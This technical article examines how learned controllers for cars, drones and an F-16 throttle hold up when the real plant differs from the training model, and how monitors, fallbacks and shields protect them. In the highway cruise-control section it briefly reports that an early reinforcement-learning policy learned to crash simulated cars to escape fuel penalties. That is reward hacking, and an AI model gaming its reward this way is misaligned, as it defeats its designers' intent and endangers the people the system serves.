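Training used a model in which the rod bends, but the certificate used a simpler model with a rigid rod. The certificate covers the bending rod only if bending changes the plant's response by no more than the disk allows, and the experiment doesn't establish this. The simulated motor also limits the guarantee because it delivers at most 20 newtons. If the network commands 40 newtons, the motor delivers half, which is a lower gain than the disk permits.

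A disk margin also guarantees only stability, and a stable car can still drift out of its lane in the wind, as the second section showed.

### Monitors, fallback controllers and filters

Run-time assurance adds protection during operation. A *monitor* checks measurements, or predictions based on them, against a safety condition. If it detects a problem, a simpler, trusted *fallback controller* takes over. A *filter*, or shield, checks each action before it reaches the plant and replaces or adjusts it if it looks unsafe.

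For the lane-keeping car, a monitor could hand control to a fallback controller with a gain of 1 whenever the car is more than 0.8 metres from the middle of the lane. In the earlier example, a gain of 0.5, weak steering (b = 0.7) and a push of 0.4 metres per step carried the car out of its lane on the fifth step. With the monitor, the fallback takes over on the third step, when the car is 0.83 metres from the middle, and brings it to 0.65 metres on the next.

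Manganaris and colleagues note that run-time monitoring scales to much more complicated systems than advance verification but gives weaker guarantees. A monitor only has to assess the current run, but it may detect a problem too late for any safe action. It therefore has to act early enough for the fallback to recover the system.

### Run-time assurance with the wrong mass

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of protection on simulated plants whose mass differed from the nominal value. The policies choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next measurement. Longer intervals reduce communication and computing but leave the plant uncorrected for longer. For the simulated pendulum, the interval ranges from 0.05 to 0.4 seconds.

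Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the angle q at the end of the interval τ:

predicted angle = q + τ·(angular velocity) + ½τ²·(predicted angular acceleration)

If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the safeguard replaces the command with one from a linear quadratic regulator and shortens the interval to its minimum. The threshold lies below the angle at which the regulator would command more torque than the motor can deliver. The regulator, the threshold and the predicted acceleration all use the nominal mass.

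Haroon and colleagues compared this with a classical scheme that always uses the regulator and holds each command for as long as the nominal model predicts a sufficient fall in a Lyapunov function. They ran 100 episodes per condition. Some policies had trained only on the nominal mass, and others on masses drawn at random between 0.6 and 1.4 times nominal. The middle columns of the table show the share of steps on which the safeguard overrode the policy.

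| Plant | Mass | Nominal training | Randomized mass | Classical scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.7× | 30.48% | 0.00% | Failed |
| Pendulum | 1.3× | 4.99% | 6.42% | Stable |
| Cart-pole | 0.7× | 13.91% | 0.16% | Failed |
| Cart-pole | 1.3× | 0.81% | 0.29% | Stable |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.7× | 0.15% | 1.23% | Stable |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.3× | 0.14% | 0.88% | Stable |

The learned policies with the safeguard stayed stable in every condition. A lighter pendulum is harder to control because the same torque accelerates it 43% more, so an interval that looks safe on the nominal model can be too long, which is why the classical scheme failed. The policy trained on the nominal mass stayed stable on the light cart-pole partly because the safeguard often overrode it, and its average interval fell from 0.317 to 0.201 seconds. The policy trained on randomized mass needed almost no overrides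 on the light cart-pole and kept an average interval of 0.296 seconds.

But the comparison doesn't show that learning caused the difference, because the classical scheme had no override. Adding the same override to the classical scheme, or removing it from the learned policy at the lower mass, would separate the two effects. The mass results also come from only one training run per method. Randomization didn't reduce overrides everywhere. They rose slightly on the heavy pendulum and the quadrotor, though the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes.

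The shorter interval is one likely reason the safeguard worked even with the wrong mass. An error in the predicted acceleration shifts the predicted angle in proportion to τ², so the same error shifts the angle 1/64 as much at 0.05 seconds as at 0.4 seconds. The monitor is least accurate when it approves a long interval, but the next check starts from a fresh measurement, so the scheme can tolerate a bad prediction as long as the pendulum is still recoverable after one long interval.

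A constant disturbance torque equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum raised the override rate on the pendulum to 88.54%. Every episode still finished safely, but mostly under the regulator's control, and the average interval fell to 0.079 seconds.

The formal guarantee is more limited than these results. Haroon and colleagues prove that, in a linearized model with enough torque available, using the regulator never increases the Lyapunov function. This doesn't guarantee that the angle stays below its threshold, because the angle can grow while the function decreases. The proof also covers only the nominal mass, so the results at 0.7 and 1.3 times that mass come from tests alone.

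On a larger quadrotor with 12 state variables, the guarantee fails even at the nominal mass. In the linearized model, the regulator multiplies some errors by 1.19 at every 0.04-second step, or about 77-fold in a second. The learned policy never triggered an override in the reported tests of the trained controller, including those with the wrong mass, so these tests provide evidence about the policy but almost none about whether the safeguard would have prevented a failure.

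### Conformal prediction and the F-16 study

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into a bound on its next one. In its simplest form, an engineer fits a model to some of the data, measures its errors on the data held back, and sorts them from smallest to largest. Suppose the nine sorted errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the order. It therefore has at least a 70% chance of being no larger than the seventh error, 0.9, so a prediction plus or minus 0.9 has a *coverage* of at least 70%.

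The method works for any model, however inaccurate, and any error distribution, but the new case has to resemble the held-back data. If the real plant behaves differently, the next error may be larger than all nine, and the stated coverage no longer applies.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses conformal prediction to protect a policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter. The simulation holds everything fixed except airspeed and engine power. In the nominal test, an STL formula requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of its target for the last ten seconds of a one-minute run.

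They compared the unprotected policy with two shields. The rule-based shield only limits how quickly the throttle can change. The conformal shield uses a simple linear model to predict the airspeed six steps ahead and bounds the error with conformal prediction. It then looks for a throttle setting that keeps the worst-case STL robustness value positive. If it finds none, it uses the setting with the highest worst-case value.

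The researchers made the test harder in stages and ran each controller 20 times at each stage. In the hardest test, they switched the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, and changed the target speed during the run. They also tightened the requirement to 2% for the last five seconds.

| Test | No shield | Rule-based shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
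| Mild | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Hardest | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the hardest test, the conformal shield met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 12 without a shield. If the shield had no effect, a result at least that favourable would occur only about 1% of the time. The conformal shield's lead over the rule-based shield, which succeeded in 15 runs, is less certain, because a gap that large in its favour would occur about 9% of the time if the two were equally good. With one failure in 20 runs, the conformal shield's true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

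The shields made the aircraft slower to respond. When the target speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second under nominal conditions, the airspeed settled in 2.3 seconds without a shield, 4.7 seconds with the rule-based shield and 6.3 seconds with the conformal one.

The 95% is a success rate in tests, not the coverage of the error bound, although Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee. They set the coverage to 70% for a single step. If errors at different steps were independent, all six steps of a prediction would stay within their bounds only about 12% of the time. The data behind the bound also came from nominal flights, while the hardest test changed the aerodynamics and the throttle. They mention that an engineer can enlarge the bound to allow for such changes, but this requires a limit on how much the conditions differ, and they give none for the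 test.

It's also unclear how much conformal prediction contributed. The shield chooses a throttle setting by predicting ahead, so it resembles a small model predictive controller. Testing the same shield without the error bound would show whether the bound matters.

### When the safeguard shares the policy's wrong model

A shared error can disable a safeguard completely, as it did with the position limit in the MPC example of the fifth section. Suppose that, with the same weak steering and wind, the monitor uses the nominal model to predict the next position and intervenes if the prediction is more than 0.8 metres from the middle. On the fifth step, the car is 1.01 metres from the middle and outside its lane, but the monitor predicts 0.51 metres and does not intervene.

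The monitor from the earlier example avoids this error because it uses the measured position and makes no prediction. A monitor can also predict the worst case over a range of parameters, as robust MPC does. If such a monitor allows for any b between 0.7 and 1 and any push up to 0.4, it detects on the fourth step, when the car is at 0.94 metres, that the next step could take the car out of its lane. A fallback with a gain of 1 then brings the car back to 0.68 metres.

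Allowing for a wider range of pushes gives more protection but causes more unnecessary overrides. If this monitor allows for pushes up to 0.4 metres, it intervenes only when the car is more than 0.92 metres off centre. If it allows for pushes up to 0.7 metres, it intervenes from 0.46 metres off centre, even on a calm day when the policy would have brought the car back to the middle by itself.

The fallback can also cause a violation. Suppose the steering responds one step late and is 5% too strong, and the car starts 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane. The policy with a gain of 0.5 would bring it back safely, but the monitor that uses the measured position immediately hands control to the fallback. If the fallback keeps control, its gain of 1 makes the car swing from side to side and leave the lane on the fifth step. Engineers therefore need to test the fallback under the same deviations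 as the policy, and to test the switching between them.

Even with a correct model, a controller can't stop the car drifting if the actuator is too weak. With b = 0.7 and a push of 0.4, preventing drift takes a command of 0.57. If the steering can deliver only 0.5, the car drifts outwards by at least 0.05 metres per step under any controller.

The same problem can arise gradually. In Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, the override threshold is 1.9 degrees below the angle at which the regulator reaches the motor's maximum torque. If an ageing motor loses 20% of its maximum torque, that angle also falls by 20%. If the angle was originally above 9.5 degrees, it falls by more than the 1.9-degree margin, and the override may start when the motor can no longer deliver the torque the regulator needs. An engineer would have to set the threshold for the weakest motor expected in service, and so override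 the policy earlier on every healthy motor.

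## What happens in cars and drones?

Cars and drones experience parameter deviations on ordinary trips. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) lists five parameters for a simulated car-following task: mass, aerodynamic drag, engine torque, tyre friction and engine inertia, which determines how quickly the engine responds to the throttle. Worn brakes can also respond more slowly, and wind and other drivers add disturbances.

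Drones are also sensitive to battery voltage. The top speed of an electric motor falls roughly in proportion to the voltage, and a rotor's thrust grows with the square of its speed. At 90% of full battery voltage, a drone can therefore produce only about 81% of its maximum thrust.

### From a wet road to a collision

Suppose a learned cruise controller follows another car at v = 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the lead car brakes as hard as it can. The follower needs a distance of

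d = v·τ + v²/(2μg)

to stop. Here τ is the delay before its brakes take hold, μ is the friction coefficient of its tyres on the road, and g is gravitational acceleration. The lead car needs only the second term. For illustration, take a delay of 0.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.8 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one.

The cars must never touch. In training, both cars always had the same grip and the reward was higher for shorter gaps, so the policy learned to follow the car in front by 1.2 seconds, which is 30 metres at 25 m/s.

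| Road and tyres | Lead car's braking distance | Follower's stopping distance | Gap left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, equal grip | 39.8 m | 52.3 m | 17.5 m |
| Wet, equal grip | 79.6 m | 92.1 m | 17.5 m |
| Dry, follower has 20% less grip | 39.8 m | 62.3 m | 7.5 m |
| Wet, follower has 20% less grip | 79.6 m | 112.0 m | Collision |

Rain alone does not cause a collision here, because it lengthens both vehicles' braking distances equally. Worn tyres alone also leave enough distance to stop. Together they cause a collision at about 14 km/h, because the wet road doubles the difference between the two braking distances from 10 metres to 20. A gap of 1.5 seconds would have left 5 metres between the vehicles. But the policy has no input for grip, and a longer gap only reduced its reward in training.

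Rain alone is enough to cause a collision if the obstacle is stationary. If the car comes over a crest and finds a queue 60 metres ahead, it stops in time on the dry road but hits the queue at 57 km/h on the wet one. It could stop in time on the wet road only if it were travelling at 71 km/h or less.

The same formula gives the effect of other deviations. Each extra tenth of a second of delay uses up 2.5 metres of the gap. If another driver merges a five-metre car into the middle of the 30-metre gap, 12.5 metres remain in front of the follower, and the half-second delay alone uses all of it. Extra load makes no difference when the tyres limit the braking, because mass cancels out of the formula. But when the brakes are the limit, as they may be on a dry road, a quarter more mass makes the braking distance a quarter longer.

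### Learned planning and learned control

How much of this the learned policy has to handle depends on what it commands. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that choose a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or giving way, and leave a conventional controller to carry it out. Other policies set the steering angle and acceleration themselves. The simulated car-following policy mentioned above belongs with these, since its command ranges from full braking to full throttle.

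*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early example of learned planning, tested in simulation. A neural network makes the driving decisions, standard feedback controllers carry them out, and a safety check covers the next short period of driving.

In this arrangement, the conventional controller can correct for a weak engine, but it can't carry out a plan that needs more grip than the tyres have. Moving 3.5 metres sideways in two seconds takes a peak sideways acceleration of about 5.5 m/s², if the acceleration follows a sine wave. With the friction values above, the tyres can supply up to 7.8 m/s² on a dry road but only 3.9 m/s² on a wet one. On the wet road, the car would slide or miss its lane even with an excellent controller. A planner therefore needs to allow for grip even if it doesn't control the steering directly.

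### The 2022 highway test

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put learned cruise controllers on a fleet of cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves form when each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb part of the wave. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) call this test the largest of its kind as of 2023.

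The researchers trained the policy in a one-lane simulator that replays recorded drives from the same highway. On the road, the policy adjusted the factory cruise control in Nissan Rogue cars by setting the maximum speed and the gap to the car ahead, which could be about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The factory system measured the distance and controlled the engine and brakes. The policy received only a signal for whether a car was within about 80 metres, not the distance itself.

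So this road evidence concerns a learned layer above a conventional controller. This design let the researchers use nearly 100 cars, when only a few would have accepted direct acceleration commands, and it kept the manufacturer's safety functions in place.

Jang and colleagues had first developed policies that set the acceleration directly. The earliest version learned to crash the simulated cars, because a crash ended the run and avoided further penalties for fuel use. They stopped this by including the fuel use of the cars behind in the reward, among other changes. Even the later versions could brake at no more than 3 m/s² in simulation. Stopping from 90 km/h at that rate takes 104 metres, so the policy would have needed other systems on the car for an emergency stop.

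The deployed controller combined two policies. In simulation, the first worked well in congestion but cut the average speed by 28% or more in free-flowing traffic. The researchers therefore made the controller switch to a second policy above 60 mph. They also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average speed, and kept it between 20 and 73 mph overall.

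#### What went wrong during the week

The deviations came from traffic and software. The researchers did not deliberately vary mass, grip or brake response. On Monday, the cruise control responded late to commands, the server that supplied target speeds sent only default values, and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was at a standstill. On Wednesday the server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it answered slowly or not at all. Friday's run, with 100 cars, had no listed problems.

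One of these faults came from a small sensor error that mattered only when a car was stopped. The controller was supposed to run only on the westbound side, which it identified by checking whether the car's latitude was rising. This worked in moving traffic. When a car stood still in a jam, however, noise in the satellite position sometimes made the latitude appear to fall, so the controller classified the car as eastbound. The fault therefore occurred in the traffic the controller was meant to improve. The researchers replaced the rule with one that compares the last ten positions with a map of the road.

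Even when the server worked, its traffic data were about three minutes old. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 2.7 kilometres in that time. The system could tolerate the delay because the target speeds only guided the policy, while the factory cruise control reacted to the car ahead.

The researchers canceled Tuesday's fleet run because of bad weather. Their log lists eight experimental cars that day, although they analyzed it as a day without automated cars. The cancellation was sensible, but the fleet results therefore don't show how the controller performs in bad weather.

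#### What the researchers measured

A system of 276 roadside cameras recorded traffic along 4.2 miles of the highway. Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest automated car. Speeds varied less and estimated fuel consumption was lower close behind an automated car.

They also looked at the spread of speeds and accelerations in the slower traffic on Friday. One measure of this spread, the determinant of the variance matrix, was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an automated car and 14.40 for those between 300 and 600 metres behind. The determinant grows with the square of the area the data cover, so the area for the closer vehicles was about 16% smaller.

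These results suggest, but don't prove, that the automated cars smoothed traffic. Nobody can know how the same morning would have gone without them, and Jang and colleagues say that traffic differs too much from day to day for a direct comparison. Traffic close behind the automated cars may also have differed for other reasons, such as where and when those cars bunched together. The fuel result is even weaker because it is based on consumption at each instant, and the traffic close behind the automated cars was also slower. Slower cars usually burn less fuel per second, whether or not they burn less per mile.

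The simulations gave clearer numbers than the road test, which has no comparable figure for fuel savings. In one congested scenario with 4% automated cars, the controller improved fuel economy by 9.1%. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) report savings of more than 15% with the same share of automated cars, on drives with many stop-and-go waves.

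The test doesn't provide a violation rate either, because the results don't count how often drivers took over, how often a car came too close to the one ahead, or how often the factory system had to brake hard. It therefore can't show how large a deviation the controller tolerates. It does show that a learned policy can run on a large fleet in ordinary traffic, with a conventional controller underneath.

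*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) summarises two earlier experiments with small-scale automated vehicles. In one, researchers added noise to the observations and commands during training, then transferred the policy to a scaled-down test track without further training. The policy cut travel time through a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained without noise. Training against an opponent worked even better. The travel-time result doesn't show whether the cars also kept safer distances.

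None of these experiments tested a learned policy that controls the brakes of a full-size car on a slippery road. A direct test would count failed stops on a track at several measured levels of friction. Crashes involving commercial self-driving cars are a poor substitute because these cars combine perception, planning and control. A crash is evidence about reinforcement learning only if the company or an investigator traces it to a policy trained that way.

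### Racing drones

Drones provide evidence about learning at a lower level of control. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to race four-rotor drones through seven gates on a 75-metre indoor track. Fifty times a second, the policy commands the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each axis. A conventional controller turns these commands into motor speeds, so even here the policy doesn't drive the motors directly.

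The drones weigh 220 grams and reach 22 metres per second. In training, the researchers randomized thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% either way and mass by up to 5%. They also added a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds. A drone at top speed covers 0.88 metres in 40 milliseconds. The trained policy then flew real drones without further training.

| Real races | Drone flights | Average share of the race completed |
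|---|---|---|
| One drone | 13 | 100% |
| Two drones | 6 | 100% |
| Three drones | 9 | 100% |
| Four drones | 12 | 90.87% |

The last column measures how much of the race each drone flew before a collision ended its run, not the share of drones that finished. Each drone had to pass 21 gates, so the 12 individual flights in the four-drone races had 252 gate passages in total. A score of 90.87% means the drones missed 23 of them. One drone can miss at most 21, so at least two of the 12 failed to finish. If the requirement is to finish without a collision that ends the run, at least two of the 12 flights (about 17%) violated it.

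The 12 flights also came from only three races, and one collision can end two drones' runs. Even the 13 clean solo flights are a small sample. If they were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

The physical races varied the number of drones, and some included a human champion, but they did not vary the parameters that training had randomized. The real drones were all built to the same design, and their nominal masses differed by at most 3 grams, or 1.4%. Training had varied the mass by up to 11 grams in either direction. The flights show that the policy can handle the differences between the simulator and these particular drones, including aerodynamics that the simulator only approximated, but not whether it could carry another 20 grams.

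It's also unclear how much the randomization helped, because the researchers didn't race a version trained without it. They did test one disturbance separately, the *downwash* of air beneath another drone's rotors. Two drones flew in circles, separated vertically by half a metre. Policies trained without downwash held their height well when flying alone but less well when following the upper drone. Those trained with it kept a steadier height and sped up to get out of the disturbed air. The experiment had 15 flights per condition and measured height and position, not collisions.

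#### When the other pilots change

The behaviour of a racing drone's opponents is part of its environment, as the behaviour of other drivers is for a car. Geles and colleagues found in simulation that policies could depend heavily on how opponents behaved.

In one group, four policies trained together, each able to observe the others. They avoided one another almost perfectly because each had settled on a different path through the gates. But each policy had learned to rely on opponents that stayed out of its way, so when it raced against copies of itself, the average share of the race completed fell to about 60%, even though the drones' mass, thrust and drag had not changed.

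The policy used in the real races had trained against a wider mix of opponents, including its own earlier versions and aggressive policies that ignored other drones. In simulation, it completed about 90% of the race with four copies of itself, the number used in training, and 56% with eight. Part of that drop may have been unavoidable, since eight drones must fit through the same 1.5-metre gates. Testing a policy trained with eight drones would show how much of the drop was unavoidable.

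A similar problem could affect a car trained only among polite simulated drivers. It might learn to start merging before there is a gap, because those drivers always open one, and then do the same next to a driver who doesn't make room.

### Carrying a load

A load hanging from a cable changes a drone's behaviour more than a fixed weight does, because it swings. If the upper end of the cable were fixed, the load would take 1.4 seconds to swing back and forth on a half-metre cable and 2.0 seconds on a one-metre cable. A controller that has learned to damp the swing on the short cable will push at the wrong moments on the long one. The cable can also go slack, and the load then falls freely. The drone suddenly has less weight to hold up until the cable jerks tight again.

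Engineers often design separate controllers for drones flying with and without a load and switch between them. Kim, Cai and Sreenath (2025), in *ROVERFLY*, instead trained a single policy in simulation to fly without a load and with loads of different masses on cables of different lengths. The policy receives a short history of measurements and commands, from which it can infer whether the cable is tight. To test its response to disturbances, they applied forces of up to 0.5 newtons, about the weight of a 50-gram object, to the drone for up to half a second.

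The policy also receives the load's mass and the cable's length as inputs. This makes the task easier than handling an unknown load, which the paper describes as its goal. The design is reasonable because a drone operator can often weigh a parcel and enter the number, but robustness tests then need to cover errors in that number. For example, a tester could enter 100 grams, attach 150, and measure how far the drone strays from its path.

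### Outside the trained range

A policy can also work outside the conditions it was trained in. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of a California highway, in which they trained a policy with 10% automated cars and a downstream speed limit of 5 metres per second. Under these conditions, it reduced fuel consumption by 25%. They then changed the share of automated cars and, separately, the speed limit, without retraining the policy. It still saved fuel when the share of automated cars was far from 10%. It also did about as well as a hand-designed controller over a wide range of speed limits, even though only the hand-designed controller received the speed limit.

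The policy could probably adjust because it observed the speed of the car ahead, which already reflects the speed limit. Tyre grip is harder to detect because, in gentle driving, a car responds almost exactly the same on a wet road as on a dry one. Neither the current measurements nor a long history of them reveals the lower grip limit until the car brakes or turns hard enough to reach it. A learned cruise controller could therefore drive through a rainy week without a problem and still be following too closely for an emergency stop. Engineers have to include hard braking in the wet-road test to detect this, or give the policy a separate estimate of grip, for example from a rain sensor or a weather report.
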